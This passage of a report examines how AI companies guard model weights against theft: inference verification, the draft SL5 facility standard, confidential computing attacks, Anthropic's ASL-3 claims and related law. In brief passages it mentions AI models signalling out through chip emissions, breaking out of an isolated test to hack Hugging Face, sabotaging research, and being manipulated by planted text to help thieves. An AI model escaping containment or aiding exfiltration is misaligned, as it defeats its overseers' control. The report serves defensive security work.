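The researchers also studied a proposal to rearrange the weights at regular intervals without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together. A thief can largely undo the rearrangement. In a test on one layer, they recovered working weights after a few dozen training steps, though recovering the whole model at once was much harder.

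### Running answers again to find hidden data

The estimate assumes the thief can use a tenth of all outgoing text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes reducing that share by having a separate, trusted server check a random sample of the answers and flag any that the model is unlikely to have produced by itself.

The check is possible because a language model's answers are mostly reproducible. The model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible token, and the server picks one using random numbers generated from a starting number called the seed. A second server with the same weights, question and seed should make the same picks. Tiny rounding differences between machines occasionally change a close pick, but most picks are not close enough to be affected.

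Rinberg and colleagues measured how often uncompromised servers produce different outputs from the same input. They sent OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini the same question 1,000 times with the same seed. At about 95 percent of the points in the answers, the next token was always the same. On a Llama model that they ran themselves, the share was 99.8 percent.

A thief who hides data in an answer has to change some of its tokens. The trusted server uses the logged question, answer and seed to calculate how likely an uncompromised server was to pick each token. This takes several times less computation than generating the answer, because the server can process the finished text in one pass.

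The researchers tested the method on four open-weight models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights: two from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. They used 500 questions from real chats, with answers of up to 500 tokens. The number of tokens that the check would accept at each point limits how much information any attacker could hide there, so they counted those tokens rather than building an attack and trying to catch it.

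For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check limited a thief to less than 0.5 percent of the traffic's capacity, slowing theft by a factor of more than 200. In the paper's example, stealing a 1-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one day. These figures apply only to Qwen3-30B-A3B.

The amount of work the check creates for the security team depends on how often it flags honest text, and the paper gives two different rates. The abstract puts the false positive rate below 10⁻², or 1 percent, while the list of contributions gives 10⁻² percent, or 0.01 percent. The paper's graphs show the rate in percent, which suggests the lower figure is intended. The rate applies to tokens, so a 500-token answer would contain five false alarms on average at 1 percent, and one answer in 20 would contain a false alarm at 0.01 percent. At the higher rate, almost every long answer would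 contain a flagged token, so the team would have to look for patterns across many answers.

The team would probably have to do that anyway, because one flagged answer is weak evidence. If 1 percent of answers carried hidden data, checking about 460 at random would give a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them. For the same chance of including at least 100, the team would have to check 12,460 answers, a small number for a service with millions of users.

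The method finds hidden data but does not stop it from leaving. A provider could hold each answer until it passes the check, or slow down accounts and machines that produce many flagged tokens. Holding answers would make customers wait and require the provider to check every answer instead of a sample.

The guarantee also rests on several assumptions:

- The checking server runs its code honestly and does not give the thief another way out.
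- A secure log records every question, answer and seed, and the thief cannot alter it.
- The thief cannot predict or influence which answers the server will check.
- The thief cannot control the random numbers that the model uses.
- Data leaves only in answers, and each answer matches a question. This rules out physical theft and signals hidden in the timing of messages.

The paper is inconsistent about the random numbers. In its description of the attacker, outsiders can choose the seed, but according to an appendix, the guarantee weakens sharply if an attacker can influence the randomness. A provider using the method would be safer if it didn't let customers set seeds, which the paper also recommends.

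Keeping the trusted server secure may be the hardest condition to meet, because an intruder who has taken over the main servers may be able to reach this one too. Rinberg and colleagues suggest giving it separate hardware and staff, or keeping it almost entirely offline. It doesn't have to be fast, so its software can be simple and change rarely.

An attacker might find prompts that give the model more near-ties between possible next tokens than ordinary chats do. The tests left out speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model by having a smaller one draft its answers. Some versions of it could leave more room for hidden data. The check was slightly less effective on prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens.

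The 200-fold slowdown also assumes that the thief cannot compress the weights. If the thief could shrink them 32-fold, the 200 days in the example would become about six. But that example gives the thief a terabyte of traffic a day, whereas the 200,000 fake accounts in the estimate by Brown and colleagues receive only 6 gigabytes of text between them. Rinberg and colleagues assume that a token can carry at most about 16 bits, and 0.5 percent of that is 0.08 bits per token, or about 0.1 bits per word, compared with the 4.8 bits per word that Brown and colleagues allow. With the check in place, the 188-day theft in Brown and colleagues' estimate would take about 45 times as long, or 23 years.

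The check is therefore most useful to a provider that already keeps total traffic low. It also depends on logs and servers that a skilled intruder may have altered. This is one reason to enforce the cap itself in hardware, as the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) recommends, so that the cap holds even if detection fails.

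## Sealed facilities and locked accelerators in the draft SL5 standard

Version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which Lisa Thiergart, Yoav Tzfati and four colleagues published in March 2026, includes a hardware cap on outbound data as one part of a much larger design. The draft covers the buildings, networks, chips and staff that an AI company would need to keep the most capable states from obtaining its weights. The company would hold the weights in a sealed zone inside a guarded building, on chips that hide the weights even from their host servers.

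### Who wrote the draft, and why it starts with slow work

The authors belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that began work in March 2025. According to the draft, the group's technical track has 100 people, including security engineers from frontier AI companies and government specialists. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives a total of about 50 participants, so the group has probably grown. The draft's acknowledgements include the security chief of OpenAI, a deputy security chief of Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, who do not necessarily endorse everything in the draft.

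The draft SL5 standard assumes an attacker in RAND's strongest class, OC5, with about 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion. It is meant mainly for a company close to automating AI research, on the assumption that such a company would gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. The whole design depends on this assumption, because a model can run on a network without outside connections only if it has no outside customers, which rules out a public chatbot.

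Version 0.1 leaves out most of the controls that SL5 would need and concentrates on those that take years to prepare. A company cannot quickly rebuild a data centre with shielded walls, or add a security feature to a chip once the design has gone to the factory. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. SL3 is much quicker to reach. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls that a company could put in place within six to 12 months.

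Even this timetable may be too slow. The draft notes that OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028, and that Anthropic's chief executive said in January 2026 that AI might build its own successors within one or two years. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, on the current path, automated research will probably arrive before SL5. The team is now building mock SL5 data centres with frontier companies, according to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

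### From the outer wall to the weights

The outermost layer is an air-gapped network on which the company develops, trains and uses its protected models. It can include several sites, such as a data centre and an office in San Francisco, joined by encrypted links that do not connect to any outside network. Each link passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited* reports that OpenAI models broke out of a supposedly isolated internal test in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, which shows that a filtered connection does not isolate a network the way an air gap does.

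Every machine on the network, and every desk from which someone can use it, has to be in a "Red Zone". The rules for these rooms come from the US intelligence agencies' standard for handling their most sensitive information:

- The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, normally without windows.
- People enter through two interlocking doors, which stop an intruder from following an employee inside.
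- Shielding and a separate power supply keep outsiders from learning anything from radio emissions or fluctuations in the power line.
- Staff cannot bring in wireless devices, and technicians disable or remove the wireless parts of the equipment.
- Two authorised people must be present at all times.

The draft SL5 standard calls for racks that process protected weights to have their own 100-decibel shielding, which cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten billion. The shielding is meant to guard against both ordinary leakage and an advanced model that deliberately varies its chips' emissions to send a message.

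The Red Zones contain the weight enclaves, which hold every system that reads the weights directly. The company trains, fine-tunes and runs its models there, and researches their internal workings. Only code that the company has tested and signed can run in an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. A researcher who would normally try ten small changes in an afternoon would have to submit each one for approval. Experiments designed by AI models run on confined machines elsewhere on the SL5 network, where code needs less review.

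The link from an enclave to the rest of the network has a speed limit built into the hardware. For example, a 10-kilobit-per-second line stays that slow even if an intruder controls every computer attached to it. Kimi K3's published files would take about 40 years to cross such a line. The draft leaves each company to choose its own limit based on the size of its models and the attackers it expects. It also keeps a requirement from the underlying US government standard to test regularly whether data can get out, which could reveal that the limit has stopped working.

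Data that passes the cap is still inside the air-gapped network, so a thief would need a second way to get it out of a Red Zone. The draft also calls the enclaves air-gapped, which is confusing because they constantly exchange data with the rest of the network.

### Disks as the official way out

A company will sometimes need to move a whole model between enclaves, for instance to start using it at a second site. The cap is meant to make that impossible over the network, so Thiergart and colleagues require anything too large for the cap to travel on encrypted physical media. The Pentagon banned flash drives to protect its networks, but under the draft standard portable storage is the approved way to move model weights between enclaves.

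Guards can count, lock up and follow a disk, whereas a fast network link would be open to any intruder at any hour. But using disks means the enclave needs at least one machine that can write a complete copy of the weights, and that machine becomes an obvious target.

The draft calls only for "appropriate physical safeguards" for the disks, but its other rules suggest what these should include. Two people must authorise any operation on protected weights, and one of them must be a custodian with the highest clearance. The company can split the decryption key so that neither person holds all of it. The key should also travel separately from the disk or, better, reach the destination only after the chips there have passed an identity check. Staff should check the disk on arrival and erase it after use.

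A thief cannot read an encrypted disk without the key, but can keep the disk until they get it, and the owner cannot change the key on a stolen copy. RAND's SL5 list reduces this risk by limiting each device that leaves the isolated network to a hundredth of the weights. The draft standard has no such limit, so one disk could carry all the weights.

### How a chip keeps weights from its own server

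Encryption protects a file on a disk or a cable, but a computer has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them. At that point, anyone who controls the operating system can normally read them from memory. Methods for calculating on data that stays encrypted are not yet practical for large AI models, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). Confidential computing instead lets the chip decrypt the weights and hides them from everything else on the machine. It works in four steps:

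1. The manufacturer builds a secret identity key into the chip. The chip can sign messages with this key, but nobody should be able to read it out.
2. When the chip starts, it calculates a fingerprint of its software, a short number that changes if anyone alters the code. It signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to its identity. This signed proof is called an attestation.
3. A key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software. If both are correct, the server sends the decryption key in a form that only the attested system can open.
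4. The chip decrypts the weights into memory that the host (the server it is plugged into) cannot read, even with an administrator's rights. It switches off debugging tools and encrypts its results before they leave.

If an intruder takes over the server and adds a line to the approved software that saves the weights to a disk, the fingerprint changes, the key server withholds the key, and the weights stay encrypted. An intruder who arrives after the chip has started sees only encrypted data going in and out.

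The same method could protect weights that a developer hands to a customer. LLaMA and miqu both leaked after being shared in this way. In September 2026 the company OPAQUE released an open standard for this, the Weight Custody Manifest. The key server sends a new challenge each time, so an attacker cannot reuse an old attestation. The developer can also withdraw access later. OPAQUE ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) points out that the 91 public tests use invented certificates, so they check the logic of the software but not the security of any real chip.

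Confidential computing does nothing for an insecure backup elsewhere, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic note.

### What current chips lack

A large model runs on many chips at once, so the SL5 draft also requires the chips to identify one another and encrypt the data they exchange. The table compares the draft's main requirements with current hardware. Thiergart and colleagues identify the gaps it lists, and the entry on links comes from VentureBeat.

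| Requirement | Current hardware |
|---|---|
| The AI chip itself controls which memory the host can read | Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a protected area in the server's main processor |
| The AI chip itself checks all code before running it | Blackwell again depends on the main processor |
| Encrypted links between chips | Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin racks encrypt every link among 72 AI chips and 36 main processors |
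| Protection against physical tampering | Chipmakers exclude physical attacks from what they promise to stop |
| Protection against harmful combinations of approved operations | No mechanism in current products |

If an AI chip depends on the main processor, a flaw in the processor can expose weights on the chip even if the chip itself has no flaw. NVIDIA says its Vera Rubin racks are in full production. Their encrypted links meet one requirement, but do not make the AI chip independent of the processor or resistant to tampering.

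The last row of the table concerns operations that are safe individually but not together. For example, an approved operation might multiply a matrix of weights by any list of numbers it receives. If the list is all zeros except for a single 1, the result is one column of the weights. A second approved operation that returns results to the host would then send it that column, and repeating the process would reveal the whole matrix. The chip's software could prevent this by accepting operations only in an approved order, as a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC does. A company could also merge the operations into larger blocks and check each block as a whole, which wouldn't require the chipmaker's help but would make the company's software harder to write.

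Outsiders cannot easily check how well Nvidia's protection works. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to piece together the design from scattered and incomplete disclosures. Only one component was open source, and the paper's descriptions of some of the others are informed guesses.

### Physical attacks and the chipmakers' replies

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed TEE.fail, which attacks the confidential computing features of Intel and AMD processors. They placed a device costing under $1,000 between a processor and its memory, recorded the encrypted traffic and worked out secret keys from it. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* explains that these included keys for signing attestations, which an attacker could also use to undermine the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. An attacker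 with such a key can make an unprotected machine pass for a protected one. Two similar attacks earlier that autumn had worked only on an older type of memory.

Intel states in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research does not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD took the same view, and neither company plans a fix, according to SC Media. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that physical access is what this technology is supposed to guard against.

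Who is right depends on who controls the building. A company with its own Red Zones can rely on guards and locked racks to keep such a device away from its servers, and use confidential computing against intruders on the network. A developer that sends encrypted weights to a customer's building has no guards there, and the customer may be the person it wants to keep out. RAND's SL4 and SL5 require protection against physical attacks, so these processors alone would not meet either level. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a guide for AI companies, nevertheless repeats one vendor's claim that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access".

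An attacker may not need to enter the data centre. A spy agency could presumably buy a processor of the right model, extract its signing key in a laboratory and use the key to impersonate a protected server. The key server would receive a valid signature, and Help Net Security stresses that a signature does not show whether someone has stolen the key. A company can reduce this risk by releasing weights only to individual chips listed in its inventory, rather than to any genuine chip, so that an attacker would need access to one of those chips.

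### Training across several sites

The SL5 draft restricts each enclave to one building, which conflicts with how companies now train their largest models. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) describes how Microsoft connects distant data centres with dedicated fibre so that they can train together almost in real time. This lets a company get round the limits on power and cooling at any one site. The draft would rule out this method for protected models, because enclaves may not connect directly to each other.

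Disks are a poor substitute. In training, each site calculates a correction for every weight, and the sites then combine their corrections. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per correction, each site would send 2 terabytes per exchange. If the sites did this every ten seconds, there would be 8,640 exchanges a day. Thiergart and colleagues give a speculative example of training in which sites exchange corrections by disk once a day. Between two sites, that would still mean 730 disk journeys a year. If one journey in 10,000 ended in theft, the chance of at least one theft a year would be about 7 percent.

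The authors list this as an open question and invite better ideas. They are also unsure whether any long-distance link, even with two encryption devices, can withstand an attack by a leading state. If none can, even the less sensitive parts of the network might have to share one site.

### Vetting staff without government powers

The draft sorts employees into five sensitivity levels. All employees fill in a private version of the US government's security clearance form, and those at the top two levels are also interviewed, along with their references. Custodians of the weights are at the highest level. They are screened again every 13 months and accept restrictions on their work after they leave.

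When vetting staff, a company can check only the records that private employers may lawfully use, whereas a government can also search its intelligence files. The authors doubt that private vetting is enough against the attacker they assume, and suggest that companies may need classified contracts or new laws. Other open questions are how to screen foreign staff and how closely a company may monitor people under privacy laws in California and Illinois.

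The escort rule could be a bigger burden than the interviews. Two people with the highest clearance can enter a Red Zone together without an escort, but everyone else needs an escort with that clearance the whole time. Because every desk on the network is in a Red Zone, the rule applies to ordinary researchers. If 300 of them lacked the highest clearance and one escort could watch five people, the company would need 60 escorts. It could clear all 300 instead, but that would give spies more people worth recruiting.

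Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protecting research ideas against the strongest attackers to have similar drawbacks, including limits on remote work, travel and communication. Such conditions could make it harder to hire researchers who have offers from less restrictive companies.

### Models whose outputs are not small

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that a company needs other controls if its model is not much larger than the data it has to send out, but they do not specify any.

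The cap could fail in the case the network was designed for. Suppose a company shrinks a model that can do AI research to 50 gigabytes, and the model writes 10,000 programs and reports a day at 100 kilobytes each. The experiments run outside the enclave, so a gigabyte a day has to cross the boundary. A cap loose enough for this work would let a thief who took over the link copy out the whole model in 50 days. The draft suggests that the protected model could send out only a short plan and leave a weaker model outside to write the code. That would reduce the traffic, but the experiments would depend on the weaker model's skill.

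Bringing data across the air gap also creates a risk, because training data, code and documents from outside may contain text designed to manipulate a model, perhaps into helping a thief. The draft requires staff to hold all incoming material in a separate area until software has screened it, and to review what the software flags. The draft acknowledges that nobody can yet detect this kind of attack reliably.

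The draft does not estimate what any of this would cost. A facility with a narrower purpose might be easier to build. RAND concluded in August 2026 that companies could already use proven technology to build SL5 sites that only run trained models. Its design relies on data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. The sites would have fixed software and few connections, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They would not suit the constant experiments that the SL5 draft tries to accommodate.

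### What other standards cover

A month before the SL5 draft, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared widely used security standards with the needs of data centres that train frontier models. It found that the standards were still useful but had not been designed for AI training. One gap concerns checkpoints, the copies of a half-trained model that a company saves so that it can resume training after a failure. Each checkpoint is a portable copy of the weights, and a company that saved one every hour would have 720 after 30 days unless it deleted the older ones. Under the SL5 draft, training takes place inside an enclave, so the checkpoints should stay there too.

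The Foundation for American Innovation also found that companies have no good place to inspect the traffic between AI chips, and that the volume may be too great to monitor. Both findings support putting a simple cap at the edge of the enclave instead of trying to detect theft inside it. The foundation recommended adding AI-specific rules to SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the SL5 draft takes that form.

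Guo and Tomlinson's analysis is NIST's own first draft on the subject, published in July 2026 as SP 800-239. It is broader than the SL5 draft in some ways and much less strict. They compare AI data centres with scientific supercomputers and discuss many threats besides theft, including chips that make silent errors. They recommend confidential computing and close monitoring, and count AI agents among possible insiders. But they say only that "some high-security AI data centers" can use a cap on data, and give no figure. They leave buildings, staff and suppliers to a separate project, so a company could follow the whole document and still have no rule about who can take a disk out of the building.

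Guo and Tomlinson conclude that AI data centres lack established standards. ETSI, a European standards body, had just published requirements for AI computing platforms, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026). The requirements include decryption tied to particular hardware and a ban on remote access to the most powerful administrator accounts. The ETSI document was probably too new to count as established.

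These efforts may yet converge. At a July workshop held by NIST (2026), the SL5 Task Force, RAND and a NIST team presented their standards in the same session. SP 800-239 is voluntary, but Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, written by lawyers, says the final version may be incorporated into government contracts, as earlier NIST publications have been. A company that wanted those contracts would then have to meet its requirements, while the stricter SL5 measures would remain voluntary.

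## How AI companies' claims about weight security are checked

Companies do not have to follow the SL5 draft, and outsiders cannot enter a data centre to check which of the draft's measures are in place, so they have to judge a company's security mainly from what it publishes. Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard is a useful example because the company has published the claim, some of the evidence and several revisions. ASL (AI Safety Level) is Anthropic's own scale, and ASL-3 is not the same as RAND's SL3.

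### The claim and the attacks it covers

Anthropic first applied the standard to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required it for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but could not rule it out. To meet the standard, the company had to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, decided whether it met the standard.

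In its report on the new protections, Anthropic considered six kinds of attack:

- taking over employees' laptops and phones
- tampering with software or services from suppliers
- breaking into offices, or coercing employees
- attacking servers and services in the cloud
- privilege escalation, in which someone with limited access gains more
- exfiltration, or moving the data out.

An attacker would use one of the first four attacks on the list to get in, then privilege escalation to reach the weights and exfiltration to copy them out. The list includes most of what is in RAND's nine categories, although RAND has a separate category for attacks specific to AI. A good list of attacks shows that the company has thought about them, but not that its defences work.

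### How the main controls work

Anthropic had added more than 100 controls. Besides the limit on outbound data, it described three in some detail.

Any employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and wait for a second person to approve the request. The permission expires automatically. A thief who takes over one employee's account therefore cannot reach the weights with that account alone. But the servers that run Claude have to read the weights to answer customers, so an intruder who takes over one of those servers may not need anyone's approval.

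A software allowlist lets an employee's device run only programs that Anthropic has approved. The company expected this, along with software that monitors for attacks, to block less sophisticated malicious programs. The allowlist does not stop anyone from misusing an approved program, as Snowden did with Wget.

Programmers must cryptographically sign each change to sensitive code, which makes it harder for an intruder to add code that copies the weights elsewhere. Some changes also need extra reviewers. A signature proves whose key signed the change, not that the change is safe, so catching harmful changes depends largely on the reviewers. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine changes, which saves time, but an attacker might be able to get a harmful change past it.

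By February 2026, Anthropic also listed controls that make employees with powerful cloud accounts log in again every hour, and that reject sensitive requests from unapproved network locations even if the password is correct. One of its earlier plans, described in the policy history on its website (Anthropic, 2026), was to plant fake model weights as bait. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open such a file, so any attempt is a strong sign of an intruder.

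### What each kind of evidence can show

Anthropic supported its claim in 2025 with several kinds of evidence, which answer different questions.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Which attackers and attacks the company prepared for | Whether the defences stop them |
| Certificate | The company has a process for managing security | How hard the weights are to steal |
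| Audit of the design | The controls make sense on paper | Whether staff follow them |
| Audit of the controls in use | Staff followed the controls in the cases the auditor sampled | What happened in other cases, or whether the controls are strong enough |
| Penetration test | Whether particular testers could break into a particular system | What a stronger attacker could do |
| Red-team exercise | Whether the company stops a simulated attack | Whether it would stop a different one |
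| Bug bounty (a reward for reporting flaws) | Flaws that outsiders found and reported | Flaws that they missed or sold to someone else |

Anthropic held four certificates or similar documents. Two, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001, are based on international standards for managing information security and AI. A third, SOC 2 Type 2, goes further than most certificates because an auditor tests over several months whether the company operated the controls it described. The company still chooses most of those controls, and customers mainly use such reports to judge whether their own data is safe.

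Sampling also limits what an auditor finds. Suppose employees opened the weights 1,000 times in a year, and ten of those times nobody gave the required second approval. A thief would need only one of those ten, but an auditor who checked 25 of the 1,000 openings at random would have about a 78 percent chance of missing them all.

Outside auditors reviewed the initial design of Anthropic's ASL-3 controls and made what the company called important suggestions. Anthropic did not name the auditors or publish their findings. The ASL-3 standard required Anthropic only to develop plans for auditing the controls in use, so the company could meet this requirement before any such audit took place.

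Simulated attacks test more directly whether someone could steal the weights, but a failed attack shows only that the system resisted those attackers on that day. If ten independent simulated attacks all fail, the chance that a real attack succeeds could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence, even if real attacks were just like the simulated ones. It would take 59 failures in a row to bring that limit below 5 percent. A successful attack is more informative because it reveals a real weakness. Anthropic reported using red-team exercises to find gaps in its controls, but did not report how many exercises it ran or how many attacks succeeded.

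Anthropic was more open about a later test, which did not cover weight security, than about the 2025 red-team exercises. In February and March 2026, an employee of METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal use of AI. The tester found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed some of them, according to ai.rud.is. For the 2025 exercises, readers do not know even roughly who attacked, for how long or with what result.

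Anthropic also reported that 5.2 percent of its employees worked in security or related roles, within the standard's range of roughly 5 to 10 percent. The staffing figure measures effort and is little evidence of what that effort achieved.

### Which attackers the standard leaves out

The standard covers criminal gangs, terrorist groups, activists, corporate spies, and state programmes that attack many targets with ordinary methods. It excludes about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. A claim of protection against "most attackers" can therefore be true even if the standard does not cover the attackers most likely to succeed.

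Anthropic widened the exclusions on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, by changing a footnote about insiders. The table compares the new wording with the wording Anthropic adopted in March.

| | March 2025 (version 2.1) | May 2025 (version 2.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Insider risk the controls should reduce | "Most insider risk" | "Basic insider risk" |
| Insiders excluded | Highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state | Any insider compromised by a state, and any insider who has, or can request, access to systems that process weights |

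In the new footnote, "sophisticated" insiders were those with such access, whatever their skill. An unskilled employee who can request access for an hour is included, but an expert hacker in the accounts department is not. The exclusion therefore covers the employees best placed to steal the weights. Two-person approval still applies to them, but Anthropic no longer claims that its security would stop them.

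Anthropic gave two reasons for the change. First, the weapons risk came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and a universal jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that reliably gets past the safeguards) was more likely to cause this than theft. Second, few employees were capable of stealing the weights, so they added little to the risk. The standard also addressed the danger of AI systems that automate AI research, where the concern was mainly sabotage by the AI itself.

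One weakness of the argument about weapons is that the number of people who could steal a model does not limit the number who could then use it. One person with approved access to LLaMA made it available to everyone. Anthropic can reasonably reply that its employees have little reason to publish Claude and would face prison if they did. That makes such a leak unlikely but no less harmful.

The exclusion also means a company can meet ASL-3 without reaching RAND's SL3, which is meant to stop insiders as well as criminal gangs.

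### Whether the weights are safe from the cloud companies

Anthropic runs Claude in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In November 2025 a critic argued on an online forum that this broke the policy. The argument had four steps:

1. The standard covers corporate espionage teams, and does not exempt those of Anthropic's partners.
2. Anthropic offers Claude in many cloud regions, so its weights are probably in many ordinary data centres.
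3. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, the thieves could get physical access to the servers and alter the records of who had been there.
4. A competent team with unlimited physical access could extract the weights from a running server.

For the last step, the critic relied partly on the paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic about confidential computing. The paper describes protections that data centres would need, and the critic believed most of these were not yet standard.

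The critic objected that Anthropic had promised something it could not deliver. The critic did not expect such a theft, putting the chance that any of the three companies would consider it worth the risk within a year at about 6 percent, and did not think using their data centres was reckless.

Two Anthropic employees replied. The deputy security chief said that ASL-3 protections applied everywhere the company ran its models, with no exceptions for cloud partners, but could not discuss particular partnerships. The other employee at first considered the scenario out of scope because of the May revision. On this reading, "insiders" included people at partner companies, as in some official definitions of insider threats. The critic objected that most readers would take the word to mean Anthropic's staff.

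The second employee then said that the exclusion was meant for people with authorised access to the weights. It did not cover partners' staff who could reach the machines but lacked that authorisation, and the employee believed that Anthropic was highly protected against them. But the employee did not know every detail of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls, and was unsure why the footnote referred to "systems that process model weights" when access to the weights was what mattered.

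Another participant defended the cloud companies. Amazon designed its servers so that no employee can log in to a customer's machine, and a security firm that reviewed the design found no gaps in that claim. Physical access to a server therefore does not by itself give access to its data. The critic answered that people with unlimited time and physical access have often broken such protections.

The critic's argument about physical attacks is stronger. Researchers had disclosed the TEE.fail attack on Intel and AMD processors a month earlier, though that does not prove that the same attack would work on the machines that run Claude. The design review supports the claim that an ordinary technician could not simply log in and copy the weights, but an executive who could order changes to the hardware and the records would be much harder to stop.

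Whether Anthropic broke its policy depends on what "insider" means and on what attacks its partners' servers can withstand. A clearer definition could settle the first question, but the second would require a test in a partner's data centre by people with physical access to a server that holds weights.

### How the claim changed in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. It dropped the lists of required controls, which it had found too rigid, and kept ASL-3 as a description of its protections. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, it will maintain or improve these protections but may change the details. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months and discloses in it any departures from the practices that an earlier report described.

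Anthropic kept the same exclusions but changed its explanation for them. The 2025 policy left out the strongest attackers because Anthropic did not expect a model at this level to make them much more dangerous. In the February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that stopping sophisticated insiders and the most capable states would take more investment in security than it had yet made. The report still defined sophisticated insiders by their access to systems that process weights, which left it unclear whether a cloud company's staff could be among them.

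In the August report, Anthropic said that no frontier developer could stop such attackers. According to ai.rud.is, it also gave three reasons why protecting weights will get harder:

- It keeps adding computing power from different providers, some with less mature security than others.
- AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defences are maturing.
- As Anthropic makes it harder to misuse or imitate its models through normal access, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

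The August report, like the February one, lists ten notable controls. Anthropic attached caveats to six of them but removed the caveats from the public version without showing which six controls were affected. In February it had marked a removal in only one of the ten descriptions. Anthropic has good reasons not to tell thieves where the gaps are, but readers cannot tell whether a hidden caveat concerns a minor delay or a group of servers that the control does not cover.

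An outside reviewer could read the parts of a report that a company withholds from the public and say whether they matter. METR (2026) did this for a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, after Anthropic gave it five passages missing from the public version. That review did not test the security of the weights.

The policy requires an outside review of a regular risk report only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and leaves out so much that a reader could not judge its conclusions. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, has also been able to ask for a review. It had not done so for the August report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought the Trust should at least do so next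 time.

At least 200 Anthropic employees can also read the complete risk report, so staff who know the systems could object if it is wrong. About once a year, an outside firm reviews whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but Anthropic excludes results from this review. The firm could therefore confirm that Anthropic published its risk reports on time without examining whether anyone could steal the weights.

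### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish

Google DeepMind says its goal for misuse risks is Security Level 2+, on a scale based on RAND's. The goal is therefore easy to compare with RAND's definitions, but it is not a test result.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger security for models that reach a "High" level of dangerous capability. It lists types of control, such as restricted access, monitoring and layered defences, and calls for regular audits by outsiders. It is less explicit than Anthropic's policy about which attackers are in and out of scope. An outsider would find it hard to show that OpenAI had broken such a broad commitment. The dispute over Anthropic's cloud partners was possible only because Anthropic's policy was more specific.

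None of the three companies seems to have published the results of an attempt to steal its weights, the size of its limit on outbound data, or the number of exceptions to its controls. Outsiders therefore have little evidence for comparing the companies' security beyond what each company has promised.

### What the law requires

Until recently, companies made all these promises voluntarily. The European Union and California now have laws that cover the security of model weights.

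The EU's AI Act requires companies to provide adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the physical infrastructure they run on. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. The code's safety and security chapter requires a company to specify which attackers it aims to stop, including insiders and outside attackers not backed by a state. The company must also encrypt any weights that the public cannot download, restrict who can access them, and keep a register of the devices and places where it stores them. These requirements cover the weights of models that customers can use only through the company's servers.

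California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from theft by insiders and outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a company could apparently comply by promising to stop only amateurs and then doing so.

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 |
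|---|---|---|
| Who can check | The EU's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model and appoint independent experts | The attorney general can sue; the law requires no outside audit |
| Reporting a theft of weights | To the AI Office, within five days of learning of it | To the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days, but only if the theft led to death or injury |
| What the public sees | Summaries of the company's framework and model reports where needed, without sensitive details | The framework, with redactions, and a yearly anonymised summary of incidents |
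| Maximum fine | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

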